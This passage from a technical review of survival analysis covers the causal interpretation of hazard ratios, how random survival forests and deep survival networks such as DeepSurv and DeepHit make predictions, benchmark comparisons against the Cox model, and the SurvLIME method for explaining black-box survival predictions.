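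The researchers accept one causal interpretation of the hazard ratio. If hazards are proportional, it equals the logarithm of the survival probability with treatment divided by the logarithm of the survival probability without treatment. Both probabilities refer to the whole population that entered the trial, so the comparison is fair. The smoker in the previous section had a 75 percent chance of surviving five years and the reference patient had a 90 percent chance, and ln(0.75)/ln(0.90) equals the hazard ratio of 2.7. But hardly anyone thinks in ratios of logarithms, and the researchers recommend plotting the survival curves instead.

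In *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio*, Ying and Xu (2023) reply that the critics define causality too narrowly. One well-known definition requires comparing the same people under two treatments, which period-specific hazard ratios do not do in their usual form. Two others, associated with James Robins and Judea Pearl, allow any comparison between the distribution of event times if everyone were treated and the distribution if no one were. Hazards can be calculated from those distributions, so hazard ratios qualify as causal under these two definitions.

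This part of the defence is sound, but their claim that there is no selection bias is less convincing. It relies on a causal graph of a world in which everyone receives the same treatment. A patient's original group assignment doesn't affect survival in that world, so the survivors from both groups are alike. But a hazard ratio compares a world in which everyone is treated with one in which no one is. In the gene example, 29 percent of two-year survivors would be high-risk in the first world and 14 percent in the second, and the graph doesn't remove this difference.

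Ying and Xu's practical argument is stronger. After an organ transplant, patients face a high risk from surgery and complications, then a lower risk than they would have had without the new organ. This pattern is hard to describe without referring to hazards. In principle, the later benefit could appear only because the operation killed the frailest patients first. In that case, they note, the survival curve for transplant patients would never rise above the curve for patients without transplants. This is a good answer, but it relies on survival curves, as the critics recommend.

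Specifying the population resolves much of the disagreement over whether the hazard ratio is a causal effect. Edelmann (2025), in *Revisiting Hazard Ratios*, proves that the hazard ratio at time t is a causal effect for the population at the start of follow-up. It is generally not one for any group of people who would still be at risk at time t both with and without treatment. Edelmann also complains that researchers confuse whether the hazard ratio is mathematically a causal effect with whether it has a meaningful interpretation. Ying and Xu mostly answer the mathematical question, while Hernán, like Dumas and Stensrud, is more concerned with interpretation.

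Martinussen and colleagues considered a replacement, the "causal hazard ratio", which covers only people who would survive to time t with or without treatment. No trial can identify these people, because each patient is observed either with treatment or without it. In one of Edelmann's constructed examples, treatment improves survival in the whole population after a certain time, but the causal hazard ratio is above 1 because treatment harms the only subgroup whose members could survive that long either way. A patient who didn't know their subgroup would still be right to choose treatment. Edelmann concludes that no measure of a treatment's effect at a later time is generally satisfactory without further, untestable assumptions.

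Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda treat non-collapsibility as a consequence of selection among survivors. Edelmann argues that his objection is separate from non-collapsibility because it also applies to differences between hazards, so switching to a collapsible measure that still compares survivors would not remove it.

For those who still use hazard ratios, Bartlett and colleagues suggest interpreting a ratio of 0.5 at one year as a comparison between two hypothetical groups of survivors. The event rate among people who would survive to one year if everyone were treated is half the rate among people who would survive to one year if everyone received the control. The ratio describes populations, and the two groups may consist of different people. Even a ratio that is constant over time does not imply that frailty is absent or that every patient's hazard changes by the same factor.

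Dumas and Stensrud would rather report differences in survival probability at chosen times. These differences don't depend on comparing survivors, and in a randomized trial researchers can estimate them without assuming proportional hazards. Bartlett and colleagues also think such measures may be preferable, although someone has to choose the time point, and a difference at five years can miss an early harm. Showing the whole survival curves avoids that choice but doesn't give a compact summary.

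In their review, Langbein and colleagues draw on several of these criticisms when they call the Cox model's presumed ease of interpretation "a fallacy of ease of applicability". This criticism is fair if interpretation means learning what a treatment does to an individual patient, but it goes too far if interpretation means understanding how the model arrives at its output, because the coefficients still describe that exactly. The 2020 claim that the Cox model is self-explanatory is plausible only in this narrower sense.

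A random survival forest would have the same selection problem. If it were trained on enough data from the gene trial, but without gene status, its predictions would imply hazards close to those in the table, and the hazard ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.79 within two years. The forest would have no coefficient to misread, but a plot of its predictions could mislead in the same way. Its two-year survival probabilities, about 48 percent without treatment and 64 percent with it, would still be right on average for patients whose gene status is unknown.

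## Why random survival forests and deep survival networks count as black boxes

A random survival forest has cut-off values and hazards instead of coefficients. Its trees divide the patients at the cut-off values, and it estimates hazards for the resulting groups. Each cut-off value or hazard is as easy to understand as a Cox coefficient, but the forest has a great many of them and averages the hazards across its trees.

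### How a forest produces a prediction

*Random Survival Forests* (Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues, 2008) sets out the algorithm. The software first draws a bootstrap sample by picking patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original data. Some patients appear more than once, and on average 37 percent don't appear at all. The software then grows a tree on this sample. It chooses a few covariates at random, tries cut-off values for each, and splits the patients where the two groups' survival differs most. It repeats this within each group, choosing candidate covariates afresh, and stops when further splits would leave too few deaths in a group. The final groups are the tree's leaves. Randomly choosing both patients and covariates makes the trees differ, which matters because averaging identical trees would give the same prediction as a single tree.

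The usual measure of a split is the log-rank statistic, which compares the number of events in one group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. Suppose the software has to split the four invented cancer patients by age or number of positive nodes. A cut-off of three nodes puts A and D in the high-node group and B and C in the other. When A relapses at 14 months, two of the four patients at risk are in the high-node group, so the expected number of relapses there is 0.5. When D relapses at 37 months, only B and D are still at risk, which adds another 0.5. The high-node group therefore has two relapses, one more than expected, and dividing that difference by its standard deviation of 0.71 gives a score of 1.41. No other cut-off on either covariate scores higher. But if the random draw had selected only age, the tree would have split the patients at about age 50, with a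 score of 1.13.

The Nelson-Aalen estimator gives each leaf a cumulative hazard by dividing the number of events at each event time by the number of patients at risk, then adding up the results. If all four patients were in one leaf, the cumulative hazard would be 1/4 after month 14 and 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 after month 37. This equals Breslow's estimate for a Cox model in which every log-risk score is zero, because a leaf treats its patients as identical.

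To predict a new patient's survival, the software finds the patient's leaf in every tree and averages the leaves' cumulative hazards. For example, a forest of two trees might be given a 55-year-old patient with two positive nodes. In the first tree, the patient's leaf is for people with at most three positive nodes and a tumour under 3 centimetres, and its cumulative hazard at 24 months is 0.2. In the second, the leaf is for people over 50 with a low progesterone receptor level, and its cumulative hazard is 0.6. The average is 0.4, so the predicted probability of being relapse-free at 24 months is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. The trees alone would give 0.82 and 0.55. Some versions of the method, including the one in *Consistency of Random Survival Forests* (2008), average the survival curves instead, which would give 0.68 here.

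### From one tree to a thousand

The first tree makes its prediction because the patient has few nodes and a small tumour. The forest's prediction of 0.67 depends on four facts about the patient and combines two trees that give different predictions. If each tree has four leaves, two trees can sort patients into as many as 16 combinations of leaves, and ten trees into as many as about a million, although many of these combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other.

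Real forests are much larger. Ehrlinger (2016), in *ggRandomForests*, grew 1,000 trees on data from 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. There were 17 covariates, with five candidates at each split, and splitting stopped once a group had three patients or fewer. Each tree must therefore have dozens of leaves, and one patient's prediction depends on several thousand comparisons with cut-off values. The same covariate appears with different cut-offs in different trees and at different levels, so there is no single threshold to report. The individual trees also mean little, because a second forest grown on the same data with other random draws would have different trees and nearly the same predictions.

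All of these steps are known. Ehrlinger points out that the forest, although often described as a black box, is still a function of the covariates, so anyone can enter patients' data and plot the predictions. But they would still be studying the forest's behaviour from outside, as with any black box.

The software can also reduce a patient's curve to one number. Ishwaran and colleagues add up the patient's predicted cumulative hazard at the follow-up times of everyone in the data and call the total "ensemble mortality". It estimates how many events would occur if everyone resembled this patient. In the single leaf with all four cancer patients, the cumulative hazards at 14, 22, 37 and 60 months are 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. They add up to 2, the number of relapses. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) describes the forest's risk score as a similar sum.

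The total does not show how the risk is spread over time. Cumulative hazards of 0.4 at all four times add up to 1.6, and so do 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Importance scores and their limits

Forest software usually ranks the covariates by importance. Permutation importance is the rise in error from shuffling one covariate, as in the German breast cancer example. Each tree predicts outcomes for the patients left out of its bootstrap sample, so the test doesn't reuse the data that shaped the tree. Ishwaran and colleagues used a variant that sends patients left or right at random wherever a tree splits on the covariate. In their analysis of breast cancer data, positive nodes had an importance of 0.037, age 0.021 and hormone therapy 0.005. They measured error as 1 minus the C-index, so 0.037 means that randomizing the splits on node count would put about four more patient pairs in every hundred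 in the wrong order.

A covariate's importance can differ from the accuracy lost by growing a forest without it. If two covariates are highly correlated and both predictive, each can have a high importance, but a forest grown without one of them may predict just as well by relying on the other.

Minimal depth is calculated from the structure of the trees instead of their errors. It is the average level at which a covariate first appears, counting the top split as 0, and a low value means that the covariate tends to divide large groups of patients. In Ehrlinger's forest, bilirubin ranked first with a minimal depth of 1.7 and albumin second with 2.5. Bilirubin also ranked first by permutation importance, but albumin ranked only sixth. Edema ranked seventh by depth and second by permutation, and platelet count ranked sixth by depth and sixteenth by permutation.

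Neither measure shows the direction of an effect. Bilirubin and albumin lead the depth ranking, but they have opposite effects in the Cox model that Ehrlinger uses for comparison. The coefficient is 0.879 for the logarithm of bilirubin and −3.055 for the logarithm of albumin, so doubling bilirubin raises the hazard by 84 percent, while 10 percent more albumin lowers it by about a quarter. Similarly, the importance of 0.005 for hormone therapy in the breast cancer data could come from a treatment that helps patients or one that harms them.

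Ehrlinger had to plot predicted survival against each covariate to find the direction of its effect. These plots can also mislead. High bilirubin lowered predicted survival more at three years than at one, and Ehrlinger took this as a sign of non-proportional hazards, but the gap in survival also grows at first when the hazard ratio is constant.

Sometimes a variable's effect on predicted survival has no single direction. Ishwaran and colleagues grew a forest on data from 15,586 patients who had heart bypass surgery. Predicted five-year survival rose with body mass index up to about 25 and then fell, and this rise and fall was much weaker in patients with healthy kidneys. Saying simply that a higher body mass index raises or lowers survival would have been wrong for many of these patients. The forest found the pattern without anyone specifying it, which is an advantage over a Cox model with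 a single coefficient for body mass index.

Such global rankings also cannot explain one patient's prediction. A rare complication may contribute little to overall accuracy but still be the main reason for one patient's poor predicted survival.

### DeepSurv: one number without a breakdown

Survival networks differ in how many of the Cox model's properties they keep. In *DeepSurv*, Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2016) replaced the Cox model's weighted sum with a network f(x), trained by maximizing Cox's partial likelihood, and kept the rest of the model. Hazards are therefore still proportional, and every patient's survival curve is the baseline curve raised to the power exp(f(x)). If the baseline survival at five years is 90 percent and the network outputs 0.99, the patient's survival is 75 percent, the same as for the 70-year-old smoker in the earlier Cox example. But the smoker's 0.99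 was the sum of 0.69 for smoking and 0.30 for age, while DeepSurv outputs only the total.

The breakdown disappears in the network's hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the covariates and passes it through a nonlinear function, in the simplest case one that replaces negative values with zero. Consider an invented network with a single unit,

f(x) = 0.5 × max(0, 0.1 × (age − 60) + 2 × smoking − 1).

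For non-smokers aged 60 and 70, the output is 0. For smokers it is 0.5 at age 60 and 1.0 at age 70, so the hazard ratio for smoking rises from 1.65 to 2.72. The ten extra years add 0.5 to a smoker's log-risk score and nothing to a non-smoker's. This interaction arises because the unit is switched off for some patients and on for others. Nobody specified it in the formula, as a modeller would by adding a product term to a Cox model.

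A patient reader can still work out how a network with one hidden unit makes its predictions, but real networks are larger. The network that Katzman and colleagues trained on breast cancer data from the METABRIC study had nine covariates and one hidden layer of 41 units. It therefore had 369 weights into the hidden layer, 41 offsets and 41 weights out of it, for a total of 451 numbers where a Cox model would have nine. These numbers have no fixed meaning, because swapping two hidden units, along with their weights and offsets, leaves the predictions unchanged. Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019) also note in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* that the training objective for such networks need not have a unique best solution.

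Katzman and colleagues also used DeepSurv to recommend treatments. They ran each patient through the network once with each treatment and recommended the one with the lower log-risk score. A Cox model without product terms would recommend the same treatment to everyone, because its two scores always differ by the treatment coefficient. In DeepSurv the difference varies from patient to patient, but the scores don't show why. The difference also can't change over time, so DeepSurv, like the plain Cox model, would miss that a treatment helps early and harms late.

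DeepSurv's log-risk score determines the whole survival curve once the baseline is known, so explaining a prediction means explaining one number. Tools such as LIME and SHAP can be applied to that number directly.

### Cox-Time and DeepHit: explaining a whole curve

Kvamme and colleagues went a step further with Cox-Time, in which time is one of the network's inputs:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(g(t, x)).

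Statisticians have long done something similar by adding a product such as treatment × t to a Cox model, but they have to choose the product themselves, whereas the network can learn how time interacts with any combination of covariates. The baseline is still necessary because training can't determine any part of g that depends on time alone, which cancels out of the partial likelihood as the baseline hazard does.

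Training takes more computation than for DeepSurv, because the score of every patient at risk has to be recalculated at every event time. Kvamme and colleagues avoid this by comparing each patient who has an event with a small random sample of the others at risk. They found that one comparison patient was often enough.

Suppose the cumulative baseline hazard jumps by 0.1 after one year and by another 0.1 after two. If DeepSurv gives a patient a hazard ratio of 2, the patient's cumulative hazard is 0.2 and then 0.4, so the survival probabilities are 82 and 67 percent. Cox-Time could give the same patient a ratio of 3 in the first year and 1 in the second, for cumulative hazards of 0.3 and 0.4 and survival probabilities of 74 and 67 percent. With Cox-Time, the patient has a separate log-risk score at each event time, and *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event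 Outcomes* points out that the survival curve no longer has to be a power of the baseline curve.

DeepHit drops the baseline hazard as well. Lee, Zame and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHit*, divided follow-up into intervals, one month long in their experiments, and had the network output a probability for each. A final step called softmax makes all the outputs positive and scales them to add up to 1. The survival probability at a given time is 1 minus the sum of the outputs up to then. Here are two invented patients:

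| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient E, probability of event | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Patient E, survival at end of year | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 | |
| Patient F, probability of event | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Patient F, survival at end of year | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | |

F has a worse outlook than E for the first two years but a better one after three. Among patients still event-free at the start of each year, F's risk is three times E's in the first year, about half of E's in the second and about a third in the third, so no single score could represent this pattern.

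The outputs can't be explained in isolation either, because they have to add up to 1. A covariate that makes an event in year 1 more likely also lowers the probabilities for later years, even if it has no direct influence on them. Lee and colleagues designed DeepHit for competing risks, such as death from breast cancer or from heart disease. With two causes of death, the network has twice as many outputs, and each patient has two curves to explain.

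The Cox model and DeepSurv assume that the ratio between patients' hazards is constant over time. Lee and colleagues inaccurately write that these models assume the hazard rate itself is constant.

The random survival forest is most similar to DeepHit in this respect. Each leaf has its own cumulative hazard curve, so the averaged curves of two patients can cross.

| Model | Contributions add up on the log-hazard scale | Hazard ratios constant over time | One coefficient per covariate | What a reader needs explained for one patient |
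|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model without product terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing beyond the sum and the baseline |
| Cox model with splines | Yes | Yes | No | A plotted effect for each covariate |
| Cox model with time-varying coefficients | Yes, at each time | No | No | A coefficient curve for each covariate |
| DeepSurv | No | Yes | No | One log-risk score |
| Cox-Time | No | No | No | A log-risk score at each event time |
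| DeepHit | No | No | No | The whole curve |
| Random survival forest | No | No | No | The whole curve |

"No" means only that the model doesn't guarantee the property. Katzman and colleagues simulated patients whose log-risk score was a weighted sum, x₀ + 2x₁, and DeepSurv's output came very close to it. However, the coefficients 1 and 2 don't appear among the network's weights. A reader would have to discover the rule by testing the network on many patients.

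### A matter of kind or degree

Researchers disagree about whether to call random survival forests black boxes. *Tackling Small Sample Survival Analysis via Transfer Learning* (2025) lists interpretability among their advantages, without giving a reason. Ehrlinger hesitates over the term "black box" but says that the forests' complexity has held back their use. In their review, Langbein and colleagues describe the opacity of such models as inherent.

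Models differ by degree in how easily a person can follow their route to a prediction. A network without hidden layers is a Cox model, and Kvamme and colleagues trained one as a baseline. The first neural network version of the Cox model, by David Faraggi and Richard Simon in 1995, had only two or three hidden units, few enough to plot one by one. A forest can likewise have one tree or a thousand, and neither kind of model has an obvious size at which it becomes unreadable.

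A large Cox model can be just as hard to follow. Suppose a Cox model has a coefficient for each of the 1,689 gene probes in the breast cancer data from the earlier section. At ten seconds per multiplication, checking one patient's log-risk score by hand would take nearly five hours, too long to count as the "reasonable time" that Lipton's strictest standard allows. But however many covariates the model has, a reader can still find out how a higher value on one probe changes the log-hazard by looking up a single coefficient. In a forest or deep network, the effect generally depends on the patient's other covariates.

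The shallow tree, by contrast, is easy to follow, with three levels of splits and at most eight leaves, but it has none of the three properties in the table. The effect of age may depend on the node count, two leaves may have crossing survival curves, and there are no coefficients. A tree with ten levels could have up to 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to take in, but one patient's prediction would still rest on at most ten comparisons.

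A reader can therefore interpret an additive model one covariate at a time, and can follow a prediction from start to finish if it takes few steps. The small Cox model allows both, and a thousand-tree forest allows neither. Under the 2020 claim, linearity is the only test, so the 1,689-probe Cox model would count as self-explanatory and the three-level tree as a black box.

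## Whether forests and networks predict better than the Cox model

If a Cox model predicts as well as a forest or network for the same patients, doctors can use the Cox model and have no black box to explain. Methods such as SurvLIME therefore matter most where black boxes are clearly more accurate. A paper that introduces a new model is weak evidence that the model is more accurate, because its authors choose the datasets and usually know their own model's settings better than those of its rivals. Neutral comparisons, by researchers who are not testing their own model, are more reliable.

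### A neutral comparison of 19 models

*A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (Burk, Zobolas and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest of these comparisons. The 2026 version covers 19 models and 34 datasets, each with at least 100 observed events and fewer covariates than subjects. Most of the data are medical, but some cover hard-disk failures, departing customers and cats waiting for adoption. The datasets range from 137 to 52,422 subjects, and more than half have six covariates or fewer.

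The researchers used nested cross-validation. They split each dataset into three parts, trained every model on two of them and scored it on the third, rotating the parts. They chose each model's settings using further splits within the training data, so the patients used for scoring never influenced that choice. On datasets with few events, they repeated the three-way split up to ten times. They ran the whole procedure twice, choosing settings once by Harrell's C-index, the version described earlier, and once by the integrated Brier score.

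No model significantly outperformed the Cox model on either score. On the C-index, the Cox model had the fifth-best average rank, behind CoxBoost, two accelerated failure time models (which describe how covariates stretch or shrink the time to the event), and one of the two standard random survival forest programs. On the integrated Brier score, it came third out of 15 models, behind oblique random survival forests and CoxBoost. Oblique forests split patients on a weighted sum of covariates instead of one covariate at a time. CoxBoost is itself a form of Cox model. It builds up the coefficients in small steps, so its log-risk score is still a weighted sum of covariates.

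The results for calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, were less favourable to the Cox model. One test, D-calibration, checks whether about a tenth of patients have the event while their predicted survival is between 90 and 100 percent, another tenth between 80 and 90 percent, and so on. Burk and colleagues list the Cox model among the poorly calibrated models on this test, and oblique and standard forests among the best. But in their discussion they describe all but three models as reasonably well calibrated, and the plain Cox model is not one of the three. On another measure, van Houwelingen's α, the forests did poorly and two penalized Cox models did well.

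The researchers call both measures experimental. A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. The Nelson-Aalen estimator did well on both measures even though it gives every patient the same curve.

The benchmark leaves out DeepSurv and DeepHit because the researchers could not find implementations that ran reliably in their software. It also excludes competing risks, images and datasets with more covariates than subjects. When a model ran out of time or memory, the researchers gave it the score of the Kaplan-Meier curve, which ignores covariates. This put forests at a disadvantage on large datasets. Oblique forests received that score in every run on the two largest datasets, yet they still finished in the top two on the Brier score.

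### What a non-significant difference can show

The significance test compares the models' average ranks across datasets, with rank 1 going to the best model on each dataset. With 15 models and 34 datasets, the test's standard formula requires a model to rank about 3.2 places ahead of the Cox model on average for significance at the 5 percent level. Only two models ranked ahead of the Cox model on the Brier score, so a lead that large was possible only if the Cox model itself often ranked low.

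Ranks also ignore the size of differences. Suppose a forest has a Brier score of 0.15 on three datasets where the Cox model has 0.20, and is 0.001 worse on the other 31. The forest could easily have the worse average rank, although anyone working with one of those three datasets should prefer it.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence against a large, consistent advantage for forests on data with few covariates. It does not establish that the models are equally accurate, which would require choosing in advance a difference too small to matter and then showing that the true difference is smaller. Burk and colleagues conclude that the Cox model is "sufficient for most practitioners", but also say that machine learning can do better on individual datasets.

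### Neural networks need more patients

Two 2026 papers give C-indexes for the networks missing from that benchmark. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* compares models on 54 mostly small datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (Pham, Cotugno and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller datasets and two large collections of intensive-care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. In those two collections, the task was to predict death from about 95 covariates recorded in the first 24 hours. Both papers promote their own methods, but the four models in this table were only baselines.

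| Data | Subjects | Cox model | Random survival forest | DeepSurv | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 mixed datasets | 482 (median) | 0.695 | 0.692 | 0.665 | 0.622 |
| eICU | 66,719 | 0.754 | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| MIMIC-IV | 58,329 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.834 |

The papers use different versions of the C-index, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Both networks did worse than the Cox model on the small datasets but better on the intensive-care data. On MIMIC-IV, DeepSurv put about five more patient pairs in every hundred in the right order than the Cox model did.

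DeepSurv's actual lead may be smaller, because Pham and colleagues give two sets of scores for the Cox model. Their results table has the values above, but their text gives 0.777 for eICU and 0.820 for MIMIC-IV, which would reduce the lead to less than 0.01 on eICU and about 0.025 on MIMIC-IV. The table's significance marks don't resolve this, since they mark some of the Cox model's scores as improvements on baselines that scored higher. The forest scored low on eICU, so a large dataset and a flexible model don't guarantee an advantage.

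A neutral study by Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, supports the link with sample size. They tested ten methods, five of them deep networks, on 49 datasets with 26 to 100,000 subjects, and used a statistical model to separate each method's performance from the difficulty of the datasets. Forests, boosted trees and networks all benefited from larger samples. The networks' predicted probabilities got worse as the number of covariates grew. The researchers think this may be due to overfitting, in which the networks learn chance patterns in the training data.

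They also found that choosing settings by the integrated Brier score instead of the C-index substantially improved the probabilities from networks and tree-based models, with almost no loss in ranking. Researchers who tune networks for the C-index and then judge their probabilities may therefore underrate the networks. Dening and colleagues argue that the usual conclusion, that the Cox model is good enough, holds only for certain kinds of data and ways of scoring.

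### Tabular foundation models

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many datasets, most of them synthetic. During this training, the network learns how to infer a pattern from a table. The user then enters the whole table of past patients, with their covariates, follow-up times and outcomes, together with the covariates of a new patient. *Survival In-Context* (2026) describes how the network makes its prediction in a single pass, without updating its parameters or tuning its settings.

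These models are harder to interpret than a network trained on one dataset. They have millions of parameters, and each prediction also depends on the table of past patients, so removing one of them can change the prediction for a new patient.

Early results gave little reason to accept this opacity. In *SurvPFN*, Böhm, Purucker and colleagues (2026) tested their own foundation model on 22 datasets with at most 1,000 subjects and ten covariates. The Cox model did best overall, but no two models differed significantly. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*, the best variant of the proposed method had an average C-index of 0.699 on the 54 datasets, against 0.695 for the Cox model and 0.692 for the random survival forest. Its integrated Brier score was 0.152, against 0.158 and 0.162. The paper gives standard errors for these averages but no significance test of the difference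 from the Cox model. Because this variant was the best of several, some of its small lead could be luck.

In *SurvFM enables tabular foundation models for right-censored survival prediction*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 17 models on 55 datasets without tuning any of them. The best version of their method reached a C-index of 0.671, and an accelerated failure time model with one coefficient per covariate reached 0.669.

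Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result so far in *SurvICL*, where they test their own model. They used 40 datasets for design decisions and kept another 63 for the final test against 20 other methods. They compared the models in pairs on each dataset by integrated Brier score, and SurvICL had the lower score in 82.9 percent of its comparisons. The Cox model came second with 71.3 percent, ahead of every forest, deep network and older foundation model in the test. The difference in average rank between SurvICL and the Cox model was statistically significant.

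The size of the dataset matters here too:

- **Fewer than 1,000 subjects:** About 70 percent of the test datasets were this small. SurvICL won 84.9 percent of its comparisons on them and the Cox model 77.2 percent, but the difference was not significant.
- **More than 1,000 subjects:** The best model on the Brier score was SurvivalBoost, a boosted-tree model that Alberge had helped to develop earlier. It won 86.9 percent of its comparisons.

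A win rate doesn't show by how much a model won, and these percentages count wins over all competitors, not only over the Cox model. The Cox model was also slightly better calibrated than SurvICL. Its average predicted survival curve matched the observed curve more closely, partly because the usual estimate of the baseline hazard ensures a close match on the training data.

SurvICL is nevertheless evidence that a black box can predict better than the Cox model on ordinary tabular data, even without tens of thousands of patients. No neutral group has repeated the test yet. The other benchmarks can't independently confirm or refute the result, because nearly all of them draw heavily on the same public collection of datasets, SurvSet.

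### Gene expression and images

On gene-expression data, black boxes have shown little advantage over Cox models that use a penalty, such as the lasso, or a preselected set of genes. Burk and colleagues review three earlier comparisons on such data:

- Spooner and colleagues found that every other model beat a Cox model without gene selection. With selection, there was no significant difference.
- Herrmann and colleagues compared penalized regression, boosting and forests on several types of molecular data from tumours, and found no significant differences between these groups. All the models ranked patients better than chance, but their integrated Brier scores overlapped with that of the Kaplan-Meier curve. Their survival probabilities were therefore not clearly better than giving every patient the same curve.
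- Wissel and colleagues tested eight deep-learning methods alongside forests and the Cox model. Irrelevant covariates generally harmed the predictions of all of them.

Consistent with this, Dening and colleagues found that networks do worse with many covariates. The reason is probably the small number of patients. With 200 patients and 10,000 genes, a flexible model can find many patterns that fit the training data by chance, and a penalty that removes most genes helps prevent this. However, a penalized Cox model that predicts as well as a forest isn't necessarily easy to interpret, as the unstable gene lists in the earlier breast cancer example showed.

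Images pose a different problem for the Cox model. It could in principle have a coefficient for each pixel, but the top left pixel might show tumour in one patient's tissue slide and healthy tissue or empty glass in another's, so no single coefficient can be right for both. A network can learn to recognize shapes wherever they appear. Alberge and colleagues list images and text among the data that deep survival networks can handle, but none of the benchmarks in this section includes images, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy a network would gain over a Cox model on images.

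The realistic alternative to a network that takes slides as input is a Cox model that uses a pathologist's measurements, such as tumour grade and size. If the network predicts better, it may be because the slides contain information that nobody had measured, rather than because the network combines covariates better. An explanation in terms of the pathologist's covariates would then leave out the source of the improvement.

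### When readability costs accuracy

In a study with a few hundred patients and a handful of well-chosen covariates, a Cox model usually loses little or no accuracy compared with a forest or a network trained on the same data. Forests and networks are more likely to predict better with thousands of patients and dozens of covariates, as in intensive care, or when the input is an image. SurvICL may also predict better than a Cox model on smaller datasets, although its lead there is still uncertain.

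Even then, the gap between a black box and a plain Cox model can overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The Cox models in these benchmarks generally had no splines or product terms. Adding them might close part of the gap, and other readable models may come closer still. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision. Five more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred could be valuable to a hospital that has to choose which patients get the last intensive-care beds, but could make no difference where every patient receives the same treatment.

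Two models with similar accuracy can also give different predictions, as in the earlier simulation of a treatment that helps at first and harms later. Burk and colleagues recommend starting with a simple model and then checking whether a complex one is worth the extra computation and the loss of interpretability. That check should compare the models' predicted curves as well as their scores.

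## SurvLIME, which explains a black box with a local Cox model

If a forest or network predicts better than a Cox model, a hospital that switches to the Cox model loses accuracy. SurvLIME lets the hospital keep the black box. For each patient, it fits a local Cox model to the black box's predictions for that patient and for nearly identical artificial patients, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation.

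The idea comes from LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME fits a linear model to predictions for altered copies of a case. In the standard version, which Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Which LIME should I trust?*, each copy keeps some features and has the others replaced. LIME weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. D² is the number of replaced features, so if σ is 2, a copy with one replaced feature has a weight of 0.78 and a copy with four has 0.37. Each coefficient of the linear model estimates how much the prediction changes when a feature keeps its own value instead of being replaced.

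SurvLIME differs from LIME in two ways. It explains a prediction that is a whole curve, and its linear model uses the covariates' values instead of a record of which ones were replaced. A coefficient for age therefore refers to one year of age, as in an ordinary Cox model.

### The steps

To explain one patient's prediction, SurvLIME proceeds as follows.

1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard from the training data with the Nelson-Aalen estimator, which treats all patients as identical.
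2. Draw neighbours of the patient, meaning artificial records with slightly different covariate values. The patient's own record counts as one of them.
3. Run every neighbour through the black box and record its cumulative hazard curve.
4. Give each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance from the patient.
5. Find the coefficients that bring the Cox model's curves closest to the black box's curves, on weighted average.

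Real outcomes enter only in the first step. After that, SurvLIME works entirely with predictions.

The neighbours are necessary because one patient's curve can't show how much each covariate contributes. If a patient has a value of 1 on two covariates, coefficients of 0.6 and 0.1 give the same curve as coefficients of 0.1 and 0.6. Only the predictions for slightly different patients show which covariate affects the black box's prediction more.

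### The objective

The black box's cumulative hazard is a step function. For neighbour k, it has the constant value Hⱼ(xₖ) between the event times tⱼ and tⱼ₊₁. The baseline has the value H₀ⱼ in the same interval, so the local Cox model predicts H₀ⱼ × exp(b·xₖ), where b·xₖ is the sum of neighbour k's features weighted by the coefficients b₁, …, bₚ.

The obvious approach would be to minimize the squared difference between the two cumulative hazards. But the coefficients are inside an exponential, and the resulting function of b is not convex, meaning that it is not shaped like a single bowl. Wherever the Cox curve is less than half as high as the black box's, the function bends the wrong way, and an algorithm that moves downhill can stop in the wrong place. Kovalev and colleagues therefore compare the logarithms of the curves. The difference is then

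ln Hⱼ(xₖ) − ln H₀ⱼ − b·xₖ,

which is linear in the coefficients. Its square is convex, and so is any sum of such squares with positive weights. Squaring the difference, multiplying by the length of each interval and adding everything up gives the basic objective:

minimize over b: Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ (ln Hⱼ(xₖ) − ln H₀ⱼ − b·xₖ)² × (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ).

Here wₖ is the neighbour's weight. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method requires every cumulative hazard to be at least some small positive number.

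This objective is simpler than it looks. The sum b·xₖ is the same in every interval, so for each neighbour the best it can do is match the average over time of ln(Hⱼ(xₖ)/H₀ⱼ), the log ratio between the neighbour's cumulative hazard and the baseline. If r̄ₖ is this average and T is the total length of the intervals, the inner sum equals

T × (r̄ₖ − b·xₖ)² + a term that does not contain b.

Minimizing the objective is therefore a weighted linear regression of r̄ₖ on the covariates, without an intercept. In this basic form, SurvLIME is LIME applied to one number per neighbour, the time-averaged log ratio. The curve's variation around that average goes into the leftover term, so it doesn't affect the coefficients.

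Taking logarithms distorts the comparison. Cumulative hazards of 0.01 and 0.02 are as far apart on the log scale as 1 and 2, but the first pair corresponds to survival probabilities of 99 and 98 percent and the second to 37 and 14 percent. To correct this, Kovalev and colleagues multiply each difference by v = H/ln H before squaring it, where H is the black box's value. They reason that multiplying ln H by H/ln H gives back H.

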